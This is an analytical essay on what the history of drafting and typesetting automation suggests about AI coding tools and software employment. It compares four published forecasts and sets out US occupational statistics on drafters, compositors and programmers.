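# What the automation of drafting and typesetting suggests about AI and software jobs

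## What drafters, typesetters and programmers do, and how they are counted

Computer-aided design (CAD) is software for making and changing technical drawings and models on a screen. From the 1980s it took over most of the hand drawing done by drafters, who turn an engineer's or architect's design into exact technical drawings. Automation also changed the work of typesetters, or compositors, who set text in type and assemble it into pages for printing. Phototypesetting machines, which put letters on film instead of casting them in metal, replaced metal type in the decades after 1950. Desktop publishing, the composing of finished pages on a personal computer, followed from the mid-1980s. AI systems now write computer code. What happens to workers when a machine does the part of their job that takes most of their hours?

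Drafting and typesetting were automated long enough ago that there is a record of what followed. How far that record applies to software depends partly on how similar the jobs were to begin with.

Economists who study automation distinguish a task, which is one piece of work, from an occupation, which is the set of tasks that one kind of worker does. When a machine takes over a task, the effect on the occupation depends on the remaining tasks, which are often not the ones an outsider would expect. O*NET's *Architectural and Civil Drafters*, a page in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists tracing copies of plans, but also calculating the heat loss of buildings, preparing cost estimates and standing in for the architect on a construction site. CAD eliminates the tracing but not the site visits. Such lists are coarse, though. O*NET's *Computer Programmers* treats writing,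 analyzing, reviewing and rewriting programs as a single task, with an importance score of 86 out of 100, so a tool that writes programs and leaves a person to review them automates only part of that task.

### From a sketch to a drawing

When drafters worked at drawing boards, an engineer who needed a steel bracket to hold a pump would decide what load it had to carry and roughly what shape it should have, then give a drafter a rough sketch, calculations and specifications. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technologists and Technicians, Except Health* (1992), part of the federal careers guide, the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, describes the drafter's work. With compasses, dividers, protractors and triangles, the drafter drew the object from all sides and specified its exact dimensions, its materials and how to make it. The drafter filled gaps in the sketch using technical handbooks, tables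 and some engineering theory, working out how to arrange the parts and how many fasteners of which kind would hold them.

In a large office, several people share the work on a drawing. Vault, a careers publisher, describes a chain in which a senior drafter makes the layout from the engineer's preliminary ideas, detailers make a complete drawing of each part on the layout, and a checker looks for errors in computing or recording dimensions. Production workers then build from the finished drawing. The engineer decides what to make, and the drafters make many small judgments in drawing it.

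Architecture followed the same sequence, but drafters and designers were less clearly separated. An architect settled the purpose, cost and style of a building with the client, made preliminary drawings, agreed a final design, and then had it turned into working drawings that gave the exact dimensions of every part. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Outlook Handbook* (1970), new architecture graduates usually began as junior draftsmen, drawing details and building models, and might rise to chief draftsman before designing anything themselves. Most states required a professional degree and then about three years of practical experience in an architect's office before the licensing examination. Drafting in these offices was therefore a career for some people and the first step toward becoming an architect for others. Drafters and engineers were more distinct, since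 employers looked for drafters with technical-institute or community-college training rather than an engineering degree.

### From a manuscript to a printed page

In 1950, a manuscript passed through the hands of several people on its way to print. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Outlook in Printing Occupations* (1953) describes its passage through the composing room, the department of a printing plant that turned copy (the text to be printed) into type. The author and editor had already settled the words. The compositor worked out the typeface, size, style and arrangement from a work order, and the Bureau's *F736 Typesetters and Compositors* (2001) defines the occupation by this task.

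A hand compositor set metal letters one by one in a small holder called a composing stick, then slid the full lines onto a shallow metal tray called a galley. Long stretches of ordinary text usually went to a linotype operator, who read the copy from a board on the machine and typed it on a keyboard of about 90 keys. At the end of each line the operator pulled a lever, and the machine cast the whole line as a solid strip of metal. Hand compositors still set headlines and titles and combined the hand-set and machine-set type.

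To check the type, someone printed a few proofs on a proof press. A proofreader compared a proof with the copy line by line, or followed the proof while a copy holder read the copy aloud. Compositors corrected the errors, arranged type and engravings into pages, and locked the pages into a form. The form went to the press, or to workers who molded duplicate printing plates from it.

Typesetting was already half a machine trade before film and computers arrived, because the linotype had been in use since the late 1880s. Film and computers later displaced a mixture of handwork and keyboard work. Hand compositors and linotype operators both normally served a six-year apprenticeship, and the operators' differed mainly in the last six months, which they spent on the machine. Employers wanted workers with enough arithmetic to work out the spacing and good enough English to catch mistakes in the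 copy before it was set in metal. A compositor with artistic ability might be promoted to planning how pages looked, but ordinarily other people decided what a page should contain and compositors did the highly skilled work of setting it.

### From a request to running software

Around 1990, a warehouse manager might have asked for a program to keep track of stock. In many large organizations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a systems analyst first studied the task and wrote a description of the data that would go in, the steps the computer would follow, and the arrangement of the results. A programmer then broke each step into instructions and wrote them in a programming language, traditionally COBOL for business. Next, the programmer made up sample data to test every part of the program, ran it, corrected the errors ("debugging") and ran it again until the results were right.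 Finally, the programmer wrote an instruction sheet for the computer's operator. A simple program took a few hours, and a complicated one could take more than a year. Most programming, however, consisted of changing existing programs.

So far the analyst resembles the engineer and the programmer resembles the drafter. The comparison does not hold in smaller organizations, where programmer-analysts did both jobs, or in software companies, where programmers often worked directly with experts in the field the program was for.

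The Bureau of Labor Statistics still treats software developers and computer programmers as separate occupations. According to its *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, last updated in August 2026, developers find out what users need, design the program and "then work closely with programmers, who write computer code," though some developers write code themselves. The Bureau's own counts imply that most do. The United States had about 1.7 million software developers in 2025, while the Bureau's *Computer Programmers* lists 121,200 programming jobs in 2024, or roughly one programmer for every fourteen developers. If developers generally left the coding to programmers, each programmer would have to turn fourteen people's designs into code while also looking after old programs.

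Engineering firms divided design and drawing between two occupations, whereas in software mostly the same people design and write the code. An engineering firm that needed fewer hours of drawing could employ fewer drafters and keep all its engineers. A software firm that needs fewer hours of coding can't make the same cut, because its developers also do design work. It can produce more software with the same developers, keep output steady with fewer developers, or move developers toward design and checking. The closest counterpart to the drafter is the computer programmer, a small occupation that O*NET defines as working from specifications that developers and others draw up.

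The phrase "most of the hours" also calls for caution because the jobs differ. A compositor plainly spent the day on type and a junior drafter spent it on drawings, but we can't assume that a developer's week consists of typing code. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that writing code is not developers' primary responsibility. That may understate how much they code, for the reason given earlier, but the Bureau's list of their duties includes analyzing needs, documenting systems and keeping existing programs running.

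The AI tools now in use differ in how much of this sequence they cover. A coding assistant suggests code or answers questions while a person writes the program. A coding agent plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input. In the warehouse example, an assistant speeds up the programmer's writing without changing the order of work. An agent can take the analyst's description and return a tested program, which covers nearly all of a 1990 programmer's job. The remaining person writes the description and judges the result, much as an engineer sent a sketch to the drafting department and checked the drawing that came back. An agent is therefore more like the drafting department than like CAD software.

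### How the United States counts these workers

Figures for all these occupations come from a few sources that measure slightly different things. The census, every ten years, and the Current Population Survey, every month, ask people in households to describe their work, and the Census Bureau assigns each description to an occupation. These household sources therefore include the self-employed, which matters here because many compositors in 1950 ran their own small printing or typesetting shops.

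The other main source is the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics program, a survey in which employers report how many people they have in each occupation and what they pay them. It gives finer detail than a monthly household survey can, but it leaves out the self-employed. The *Occupational Outlook Handbook* combines data from different sources. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Drafters*, for example, takes its pay figures from the employer survey and its job total from separate ten-year employment projections. The Handbook's job totals can include the self-employed, who made up 6 percent of computer programmers in 2024.

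Industry figures can also mislead. In 1949 the printing and publishing industries had about 725,000 jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but only about half a million of them were for production and related workers. The rest were for reporters, clerks, salesmen and managers. Most of the production workers were not compositors, and thousands of printing workers had jobs outside the industry, in government agencies, libraries and factories that printed their own labels. Employment in the printing industry and the number of typesetters can therefore fall at different times and by different amounts.

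### Why the long series break

The number of people counted in an occupation can change just because the government redefines it. Every US census of the twentieth century used a different list of occupations. Researchers can recode later censuses to the 1950 list, which works tolerably well for drafters and compositors because both were on it. That list had no category for computer workers, whom the census first counted in 1960.

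Sometimes a whole occupation moves to a different category. In 1951 the Bureau of Labor Statistics described compositors as skilled craftsmen. By 2001 it classified them as printing machine operators, within the larger group of machine operators, assemblers and inspectors, even if they set type by hand. A chart of craft employment that spanned such a change would stop counting typesetters even if none of them had lost a job.

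When workers adopt a new tool, statisticians have to decide whether they now have a new occupation. Some people expected "CAD operator" to become a separate occupation, but by 1992 the Bureau of Labor Statistics had decided that someone who produced technical drawings with CAD was still a drafter and still needed all the traditional knowledge. The federal classification did, however, list desktop publishers separately from typesetters. The job counts therefore make the two histories look more different than they were. Drafters who changed tools stayed in the drafting figures (about 326,000 jobs in 1990 and 180,200 in 2025), while typesetters who changed tools could drop out of the typesetting figures.

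Software jobs are the hardest to count, because job titles have changed as fast as the work. The 2018 federal classification has separate codes for developers, programmers, testers, web developers and interface designers, as a Bureau of Labor Statistics table of projections shows. The government counted about 565,000 computer programmers in 1990. A 2017 wage table on the site of the New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions gives a national figure of 271,200, under an older code number. The Handbook's figure for 2024 is 121,200, nearly four-fifths lower than in 1990, even though the country kept writing software. Some programming work did disappear or move to other workers, but a large part of the fall is probably people whose employers now call them developers. The totals don't show how much of the fall is due to each.

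Counts from neighboring years may not be comparable. Orbyt Jobs (2026), a job site that republishes federal wage data, gives 92,230 programmers for May 2025, about a quarter fewer than the Handbook's 121,200 a year earlier. But the site's figure comes from the employer survey, which leaves out the self-employed. They account for some 7,000 of the 29,000 difference, and the rest mixes real change with differences of method. The site also repeats the Bureau's advice not to use the employer survey as a time series, because occupational categories and survey methods change between releases. Each release also pools three years of responses, so an estimate for 2025 rests partly on what employers reported two or more years earlier. A sudden change in hiring, of the kind people now look for in software, would therefore show up late and look smaller than it was.

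Adding the codes together avoids some of these problems. Developers, programmers and testers hold about 2.0 million jobs in the latest Handbook figures, and that total doesn't change when a firm retitles its programmers. But the total also can't show a shift from coding to design. The separate codes, though flawed, are the only official evidence on whether that shift is happening.

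## Four forecasts for software work, and what each predicts

Software developers mostly design what they code, so a tool that writes code could shrink their occupation, enlarge it, or change their daily work. People who have watched the same coding agents have forecast each of these outcomes. Others expect AI to do the designing and checking too, which would leave developers with little other work to move to. Forecasters cite drafters and typesetters as precedents, but also cloth, computer chips, bridges and farms. Their choice of precedent usually determines their forecast.

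### Coding becomes a cheap skill

Ben Congdon, a tech lead at a software company, compared programmers to drafters in *The Decline of the Software Drafter* (December 2025). During 2025 he gave coding agents more and more of his programming, including changes to old, complex systems that his employer depended on. By the end of the year he judged that an experienced engineer could produce more than 90 percent of production-ready code by prompting alone, and he looked for a trade that had been through something similar.

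Congdon settled on drafters because they were a separate occupation from the engineers they drew for. CAD technicians still exist, but he regards their skill as more of a commodity than engineering. A software engineer's job combines design, production and maintenance, so he expects the profession itself to split, with jobs that are mostly production shrinking and becoming commoditized while jobs deeply involved in design do not.

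Congdon expects people to produce far more software as the cost falls, and he does not predict the end of software engineering. After agents took over most of the typing, his own days were still full of running infrastructure, investigating rare failures, reviewing code from colleagues and agents, and writing designs. He thinks the 10 percent of coding that agents can't yet do should become extremely valuable, and that employers will start to expect from junior engineers the initiative they now expect from senior ones. But he no longer believes in stable employment for someone who is only a coder.

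Congdon says it's unclear how many software engineers are "drafters" in this sense, and the forecast is hard to test without that number. If he meant only the people the government classes as computer programmers, most of the shrinking would already have happened. He seems to mean a wider group that includes many people with the title of engineer.

Congdon's historical evidence is thin too, as he admits. He found only spotty labor statistics with the effort he was willing to make, and he labels the figures in his footnote a "vibe check": 111,000 drafters in 1940, about 55,000 in 1990, 200,000 in 2000 and 193,000 in 2023. The 1990 figure can't belong to the same series, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about six times as many drafting jobs that year. He uses drafting as a precedent for shrinking employment, but his last two figures show a decline of less than 4 percent over 23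 years. He based his prediction on a general impression of what CAD did, and it could still be right.

### Cheaper code brings more software and more developers

The economist James Bessen (2026) reports in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs* that the number of software developers in the United States rose by more than 400,000 after the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and reached a record 2.5 million in February 2026. (His total is well above the Handbook's 1.7 million, so he must be using a broader count.) Bessen doesn't take this growth as a sign that the tools do little. He finds that the country's inflation-adjusted software output per developer grew 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025.

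Total output, though, grew by about 9.3 percent a year. When output grows faster than output per developer, employers need more developers, even though each piece of software takes less labor. At those two rates, they would need about 3 percent more each year. The developer headcount Bessen reports rose faster, by roughly a fifth in a little over three years, so the series aren't fully consistent. He calls the recent productivity data only suggestive.

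Bessen argues that automation lowers prices, improves quality and makes new products possible, and that customers respond by buying much more. Output per developer rose 150 percent between 2003 and 2025, helped by cloud computing, automated testing and open-source software, and employment still grew. He sees no reason why a further 50 percent gain from AI should work differently.

Engineers have made the same case from their own experience. Addy Osmani (2025), in *The Efficiency Paradox*, points out that programmers wrote far more software, and more ambitious programs, after high-level languages replaced assembly language (instructions close to the machine's own). Matt Godbolt (2025), in *AI coding*, uses the example of chip design. Engineers drew the 3,500 transistors of the 6502, the processor in many early home computers, by hand on acetate sheets. Software then took over the layout, and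 engineers went on to design chips with billions of transistors. But Godbolt concedes that an AI agent once surprised him with creative suggestions for a project, which circuit-design tools never did.

Bessen also says his forecast would fail under either of two conditions. The first is that customers run out of uses for new software. Textile employment grew for more than a century while machines eliminated most of the labor in a yard of cloth, and the growth ended when people had enough clothes and lower prices no longer attracted many more buyers. The second is that software needs no human labor at all. Bessen disagrees with those who expect full automation on this point, because he thinks people will still have to design and verify products in the near future.

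The Jevons paradox is the nineteenth-century observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total use of it. In *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, Stephan Schmidt (2026) accepts that cheaper code will bring more software but denies that it will bring more developers. He argues that companies are shorter of good ideas than of people to code them, and that restaurant owners, coaches and teachers who never employed a developer will build most of the new software themselves. If he is right, Bessen's output series could keep rising while the number of developers fell.

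Official forecasters are closer to Bessen, at least for the part of the economy where many developers work. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that professional, scientific and technical services will gain 926,700 jobs between 2025 and 2035, a rise of 8.6 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for all employment. The Bureau attributes the growth to demand for AI-based systems, research and consulting. But the sector also includes law and accounting firms, and an industry can grow while one of its occupations shrinks.

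### The work moves to specifying and checking

In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), Ina Schieferdecker, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Berlin, argues from the history of typesetters instead. Desktop publishing digitized much of their production work and made it accessible to other people, which partly dissolved the separation between authors, designers, typesetters and prepress (the preparation of pages for printing). Much of the typesetters' manual work disappeared, but typography and design were still needed. Schieferdecker sees this more as a change in the profession's position than as its end, with machines taking over the standard steps and human work moving toward design, selection and judging quality.

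She expects the same in software, with engineers writing less code and spending more time stating precisely what a system should do, planning its overall structure, setting quality goals, and checking that the result meets them. In her view, software differs fundamentally from typography because faulty software can cause economic damage or endanger people. Someone has to answer for the result, so she thinks engineers become more necessary as machines write more of the code.

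Schieferdecker cites a study in which 82 percent of the professional developers surveyed were spending less time writing code, with their work shifting toward checking, which the researchers call "supervisory engineering work." In the same study, 84 percent reported productivity gains both at the outset and six months later, but the share who felt that some aspect of their working experience had worsened rose from 14 to 27 percent. Another study she cites examined 304,362 code changes written by AI and found 484,606 problems, mostly signs of poor design. About a quarter of the problems were still there in the latest version of the code. When code takes less work to produce, there is more of it to review and repair, so the people who can do that become relatively scarce.

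Her typesetter comparison doesn't show, though, that the people who did the lower-level tasks move up to the higher-level ones. On her account typography outlived the compositor's craft, but compositors may not have done the typography afterwards. If desktop publishing allowed authors and designers to set their own type, compositors may have lost the work to them. Schieferdecker gives no employment figures that would settle this, and the only work she cites for the history is a study of experimental typography between 1909 and 1923.

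Christopher Meiklejohn (2026) makes that possibility explicit, perhaps without meaning to, in *Software Engineering Is Becoming Civil Engineering*. He compares the present with the eighteenth century, when structural design separated from the building crafts. A structural engineer designs a bridge so that a welder who does the job correctly can't bring it down. Meiklejohn thinks software engineers will design the platform, meaning the databases, safeguards and release systems that let other people add features without breaking anything.

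In this forecast, the counterparts of the welders are product managers and other non-programmers who describe what they want to an AI agent. Meiklejohn is building an app this way with non-technical collaborators. The engineers who write features today have no obvious place unless they become platform designers, and he says only that the *best* ones will. He also worries about where senior engineers will come from, since people learn to design safe systems by building things that break.

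In *tl;dr*, Eunsuk Kang and Shaw (2024) suggest why specifying and checking might resist automation when coding did not. They distinguish programmers, who write code toward goals that someone else has set, from engineers, who are responsible for a system's design, structure and quality. Engineers rely on tacit knowledge, which stays undocumented in people's heads, so Kang and Shaw think that understanding a problem and exploring designs will probably never be fully automatic.

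Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide software work into deciding, executing and delivering. AI compresses execution, and they argue that more capable models alone won't overcome the obstacles in the other two. They expect firms to adjust by hiring more slowly, since firms that fire people lose the knowledge that makes AI useful. They are cautiously optimistic about demand for software engineering but acknowledge that individual careers may be rocky.

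### AI takes over design and checking too

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei expects AI to automate software work from end to end. He is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he has a commercial interest in what agents can do, but he has explained his reasoning in more detail than most people who share his view.

His precedent is farming. Better plows made farmers more productive and raised their wages. Threshing machines and seed drills then did parts of the job entirely, and the farmer's remaining work became more valuable. A worker whose machines do 90 percent of the job can do ten times as much of the last 10 percent. Farm employment collapsed only when machines did nearly everything, and the displaced workers went to factories and later to offices. In this pattern workers do well for a long time before their jobs disappear, so growing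 employment today wouldn't refute his forecast.

Amodei expects AI to be harder on workers than farm machinery was, for four reasons. AI is improving faster than people can change jobs. It can do such a wide range of mental work that neighboring jobs, and the new jobs that automation usually creates, are exposed too. It seems to overtake weaker workers first and then stronger ones, in many fields at once, so the people it displaces can't easily retrain. Finally, AI companies record what each model does badly and train the next one on those tasks, often within months. This last reason most directly challenges the comparison with CAD, because drafters relied on the parts of the job that the machine couldn't do, and AI companies would train the next model on those parts.

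In a footnote he grants that writing all the code is very different from doing an engineer's whole job, which also includes testing, managing computing systems and revising products. But he thinks AI may soon do the whole job. His best-known prediction, first made in 2025, is that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, or by 2030 at the latest. Newspapers have been less careful with the date. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) appeared in late November with "within five years" still in the headline.

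A bolder version of this forecast is close to its deadline. Jacqueline Munis (2026) reports in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* that in February the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggested the job title of software engineer could be gone by the end of the year. Anthropic was still recruiting technical staff in the fall.

So far, changes in Anthropic's own workforce fit Schieferdecker's forecast at least as well as Amodei's. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Nathan Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Junior technical positions made up a smaller share of its hiring, and hiring managers had begun to value autonomy and judgment over skill in implementation. Human attention was the bottleneck, and even employees outside the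 technical teams would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

Amodei has since softened the forecast, or at least its tone. Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2026 he cited both the Jevons paradox and Amdahl's law, the computing principle that the slowest component limits the speed of a whole system. By that reasoning, if AI automates most of a job, the part that people still do sets the pace, and those people stay valuable. He added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies.

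In *We are all Product Engineers now*, Laurie Voss, writing as Seldo (2026), expects automation across the whole software process but still plenty of developers. Voss assumes that agents will learn to review, maintain and release code, as they have already learned to write it, and that the need for software has no practical upper limit. People may be left to decide what to build, define what counts as good, and make the result pleasant to use, a job Voss calls product engineering. This job is much narrower than the one Schieferdecker describes, which includes architecture and checking.

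### Predictions that the evidence can test

Few of the forecasters make a prediction on every point. Congdon never mentions wages, and Schieferdecker calls the effect on total demand for software an open empirical question. Predictions marked "inferred" in the table follow from a forecast's reasoning, but its proponents don't state them.

| | Coding becomes a cheap skill (Congdon) | More software, more developers (Bessen) | Work moves to specifying and checking (Schieferdecker) | AI takes the whole job (Amodei) |
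|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Headcount** | Jobs that are mostly coding shrink; design-heavy jobs do not | Total rises while output grows faster than output per developer | The occupation survives; its size is left open | Can rise at first, then falls steeply |
| **Pay** | Falls for coders relative to designers (inferred) | Holds or rises (inferred) | Higher premium for architecture and checking (inferred) | Can rise at first; very low for many displaced workers later |
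| **Entry-level hiring** | Fewer openings for people who only code; the rest demand initiative | Holds, or dips and then recovers (inferred) | Beginners lose routine coding and need another way to learn | Falls first and furthest, by half across office work by 2030 |
| **New roles** | A cheaper coding technician, like the CAD technician (inferred) | Work on new products; junior jobs supervising AI | Platform engineers and supervisors of agents | Few that last, because AI learns the new jobs too |
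| **Who gains** | Engineers who design; buyers of code (inferred) | Customers, through lower prices and better products; developers | A few AI providers; engineers with judgment (inferred) | AI and chip companies and their owners |

Two entries in the last row need explaining. Schieferdecker expects organizations to fit their tools, tests and habits to one provider's models until switching becomes too expensive, which she calls "software production lock-in." Amodei values the world's labor at about $60 trillion a year, so a company that supplied a quarter of it at a fifth of what people charge would take in $3 trillion a year.

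All four forecasts allow for more software, less coding by hand, a decline in the occupation that the government calls computer programmer, and a fall in junior hiring, at least for a while. Jon Hays, whose prediction Reece (2026) quotes approvingly, expects demand for software to keep growing while young people avoid the profession, and foresees a shortage of engineers within several years. A drop in hiring of new graduates therefore doesn't favor any one forecast, though many people treat it as proof that AI is replacing programmers. Later changes in hiring would help distinguish the forecasts, because Hays expects beginners to become scarce, their pay to rise, and hiring to recover, while Amodei expects the decline to spread to experienced engineers.

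Total headcount can distinguish Bessen's forecast from Congdon's if it covers developers, programmers and testers together. It can't yet distinguish Bessen's from Amodei's, because both are consistent with growth now. Bessen and Amodei disagree about how far the automation goes. Bessen has in mind a productivity gain of around 50 percent. If machines did nine-tenths of the work, each developer's output would be ten times as large, and employment would hold only if customers wanted ten times as much software.

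The time people spend checking is a better way to test Schieferdecker's forecast against Amodei's. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Fiona Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools and found that coding productivity rose but the gains didn't fully reach output or employment. Where firms adopted agents, code review took longer, reviewers commented more, and more changes needed revision. Schieferdecker's forecast requires this review bottleneck to last. If Amodei is right about gaps, AI will take over the reviewing as well, and people will spend fewer hours on each change without an increase in faults.

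Congdon's and Schieferdecker's forecasts are the hardest to tell apart, since both predict that coding will lose value and design will gain it. They differ over what happens to today's coders. If Schieferdecker is right, these coders will be working a few years later as architects, platform engineers and supervisors of agents, at similar or better pay. If Congdon is right, many will have left, or will be doing a lower-paid version of the old job alongside a smaller group of designers. Employment totals for an occupation can't show which has happened, because a profession can end up the same size whether it retrains its members or replaces them. Telling the two apart requires records that follow individual workers or, failing that, evidence on the ages and pay of those who stayed.

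## What happened to drafters after computer-aided design

The United States had more drafting jobs in 1990 than in 1982, even though employers bought CAD systems throughout those years. By 2025 the number had fallen by almost half. CAD caused some of that fall, as did a collapse in construction after 2008 and the sending of drawing work abroad. After inflation, drafters earned about as much in 2025 as in 2006.

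### From Sketchpad to building models

CAD came out of research in the late 1950s and early 1960s on making computers display lines and shapes instead of numbers and text. In 1963 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated Sketchpad, a program funded by the Department of Defense. A user could draw on the screen with a light pen, a pen-shaped pointer wired to the computer, then move or change the drawing. According to *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984), a report by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, such systems were expensive prototypes that needed most of the power of the largest computers of the time. Most early users were therefore aircraft, car and electronics manufacturers. Boeing began using CAD in the late 1950s, and on its 757 and 767 airliners it used CAD for families of similar parts, such as wing ribs, to minimize redrawing.

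Early CAD systems automated the repetition in drafting. A drafter at a board had to draw each of forty identical bolt holes by hand, then erase and redraw if the engineer lengthened the part. With CAD, the drafter drew one hole, had the computer copy it, and edited the part on the screen. The software could also move, resize or rotate pieces of a drawing, and it stored each drawing as a file that a colleague could edit. People still decided which views the workshop needed and how many fasteners would hold a part. An unusual shape could still be easier to draw with a pencil.

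Cheaper machines then brought the same operations to ordinary offices. In December 1982 a new company, Autodesk, released AutoCAD for desktop computers. Prices were falling steeply when the Office of Technology Assessment surveyed them. A reasonably powerful system built around a minicomputer typically cost about $500,000, while some microcomputer systems sold for $10,000 to $20,000. The country had an estimated 32,000 CAD workstations at the end of 1983. Even if engineers had used none of them, there was only about one workstation for every nine drafters. Twenty years later the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that most drafters used CAD, and the next few editions of its Handbook described CAD use as nearly universal.

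Three-dimensional modeling changed the work more than the move from paper to screen did. On a flat CAD drawing, the drafter still draws the front, top and side of an object separately and makes sure they agree. In a three-dimensional system, someone models the object once, and the software can show it from any side. Some systems in 1984 could already calculate an object's volume and density, test it for stress, and send its dimensions straight to a machine tool, so a manufacturing engineer did not have to interpret a drawing. Building information modeling (BIM) later applied the idea to construction, where architects, engineers, construction managers and drafters now work on one shared digital model.

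When the pump bracket from the drawing-board era is drawn in flat CAD, the engineer still gives the drafter a sketch, and the drafter turns it into a drawing sooner. But if the engineer builds a three-dimensional model of the bracket to see whether it will bend, the engineer has already done much of what the drafter used to do.

### How much time CAD saved

CAD was typically reported to be two to six times as fast as hand drafting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, though reports ranged from half as fast to 100 times as fast. Many of these comparisons covered a narrowly defined task and left out the time a drafter spent setting up the machine, managing files or recovering from a crash. The gains were larger for adding detail, making revisions and testing designs than for designing something new.

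A more believable figure may come from Prototype and Plastic Mold, a small Connecticut firm that made metal molds for plastic parts. Its president reported that CAD let the firm produce a design about twice as fast. One Saturday morning the firm received a mold's specifications by air express and planned to send back finished drawings that evening, which it said would have been impossible by hand.

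The country had 302,000 drafters in 1982 and 326,000 in 1990. If employers had wanted no more drawings than before, they would have needed only 151,000 drafters working twice as fast, or about 50,000 working six times as fast. Since employment grew, either employers wanted far more drawings or drafters' total output rose much less than their drawing speed, and probably both were true. A drafter who spends half the week drawing and the other half on calculations, checking and talking to engineers gets only 60 percent more done when drawing becomes four times as fast.

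Some of the saved time went into extra work. Designers who had built three or four prototypes could try a dozen or even a hundred variations on the screen. Tupperware hired more drafters after it adopted CAD because the department could produce more. Chrysler, which was expanding its CAD network, planned to use the saved hours for tooling and product testing, without employing more engineers and designers.

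### The number of drafters since 1940

No single count of drafters covers the whole period. The Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex* goes back furthest, and it counts people, including those out of work. *Occupational employment projections through 1995* (Silvestri, Lukasiewicz and Einstein, 1983) gives Bureau of Labor Statistics job counts for 1979 and 1982. The later figures come from the Handbook, some of them through sites that repeat it, such as Athens Tech's *Drafting Technology* catalog page and CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for Drafters*.

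| Year | Drafters | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 82,000 | People, census |
| 1950 | 127,000 or 136,000 | People, census (depending on the occupational list) |
| 1960 | 219,000 | People, census |
| 1970 | 294,000 | People, census |
| 1979 | 307,000 | Jobs, Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 1982 | 302,000 | Jobs, Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 1990 | 326,000 | Jobs, Handbook |
| 2006 | 253,000 | Jobs, Handbook |
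| 2008 | 251,900 | Jobs, Handbook |
| 2012 | 199,800 | Jobs, Handbook |
| 2016 | 207,700 | Jobs, Handbook |
| 2018 | 199,900 | Jobs, Handbook |
| 2019 | 200,900 | Jobs, Handbook |
| 2025 | 180,200 | Jobs, Handbook |

The least reliable comparison is between 1990 and 2006, because the government adopted a new occupational classification in between, and some of the 73,000 jobs that disappeared may only have changed category. If Congdon's figure of 200,000 drafters for 2000 is right, the occupation grew by a quarter in the next six years, which is hard to believe. His figure and the Handbook's probably come from different counts. The Handbook figures from 2006 onward are more comparable.

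The number of drafters nearly stopped growing in the 1970s, when hardly anyone had CAD, apparently because the number of engineers stopped growing too. The census counted 1.23 million engineers in 1970, and Silvestri and colleagues give 1.20 million for 1982. At every count from 1940 to 1982 there were roughly four engineers for each drafter, through a world war, the space program and the arrival of the first CAD systems. This steady ratio suggests that each engineer's work created a fairly fixed amount of drawing for someone else to do.

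The ratio of drafters to engineers has since fallen. Even if the country had no more engineers today than in 1982, it would have almost seven for each drafter, and engineering employment has grown since then. The decline is what one would expect if drafters draw faster and engineers do more of the drawing.

### The building slump, offshoring and engineers who draw

The sharpest loss came between 2008 and 2012, when 52,100 drafting jobs disappeared. Multiplying each industry's share of drafters by the total number of drafters for each year shows which industries lost them. The shares for 2008 come from the Athens Tech page, those for 2012 and 2018 from later editions of that page, and those for 2025 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

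| Employer | 2008 | 2012 | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, engineering and related firms | 131,000 | 86,000 | 100,000 | 88,000 |
| Manufacturing | 60,000 | 56,000 | 56,000 | 38,000 |
| Construction | not given | 14,000 | 14,000 | 23,000 |
| All drafters | 251,900 | 199,800 | 199,900 | 180,200 |

Architecture and engineering firms account for about 45,000 of the 52,100 lost jobs, and manufacturers for only 4,000 or 5,000. Each industry figure could be off by a thousand or so because the shares are rounded to whole percentages. The firms that designed buildings let drafters go because clients commissioned fewer buildings, not because CAD suddenly improved in 2008.

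Only some of the drafting jobs lost in the building slump came back when building recovered. Design firms regained about 14,000 by 2018 but had lost most of them again by 2025. The national total was almost exactly the same in 2018 as in 2012. The slump explains when the jobs disappeared, but not why so few returned. Firms had probably learned to produce drawings with fewer drafters, so they didn't need to rehire when work picked up. A firm can put off reorganizing its drafting while it is busy, but not when it has just lost half its commissions.

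Another source suggests that the decline may have begun before the slump. FRED's *Employed full time*, a series from the monthly household survey on the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data site, counts only drafters in full-time wage and salary jobs. It fell from 206,000 in 2002 to 161,000 in 2007, during a housing boom, and then to 118,000 in 2010. But the series is noisy, rising from 93,000 in 2016 to 122,000 a year later, and the Handbook shows almost no change between 2006 and 2008, so this is weak evidence at best of an early decline.

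The losses by specialty are also hard to explain if construction was the lasting cause. In 2006, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, there were 116,000 architectural and civil drafters, 78,000 mechanical drafters and 35,000 electrical and electronics drafters. By 2025 the number of architectural and civil drafters, whose work depends on construction, had fallen by only 10 percent, to 104,100, while the mechanical and electrical groups had each shrunk by 46 percent.

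Part of the explanation is that American manufacturers employ fewer people to design things. Manufacturing had about 63,000 drafters in 2006 and 38,000 in 2025. But mechanical and electrical drafters together lost about 52,000 jobs, so even if they held all of the roughly 25,000 lost manufacturing jobs, more than half of their losses came in other industries. The Bureau notes that architectural and civil drafters are more involved in early design than other drafters. Mechanical drafters more often receive a design that an engineer has already modeled.

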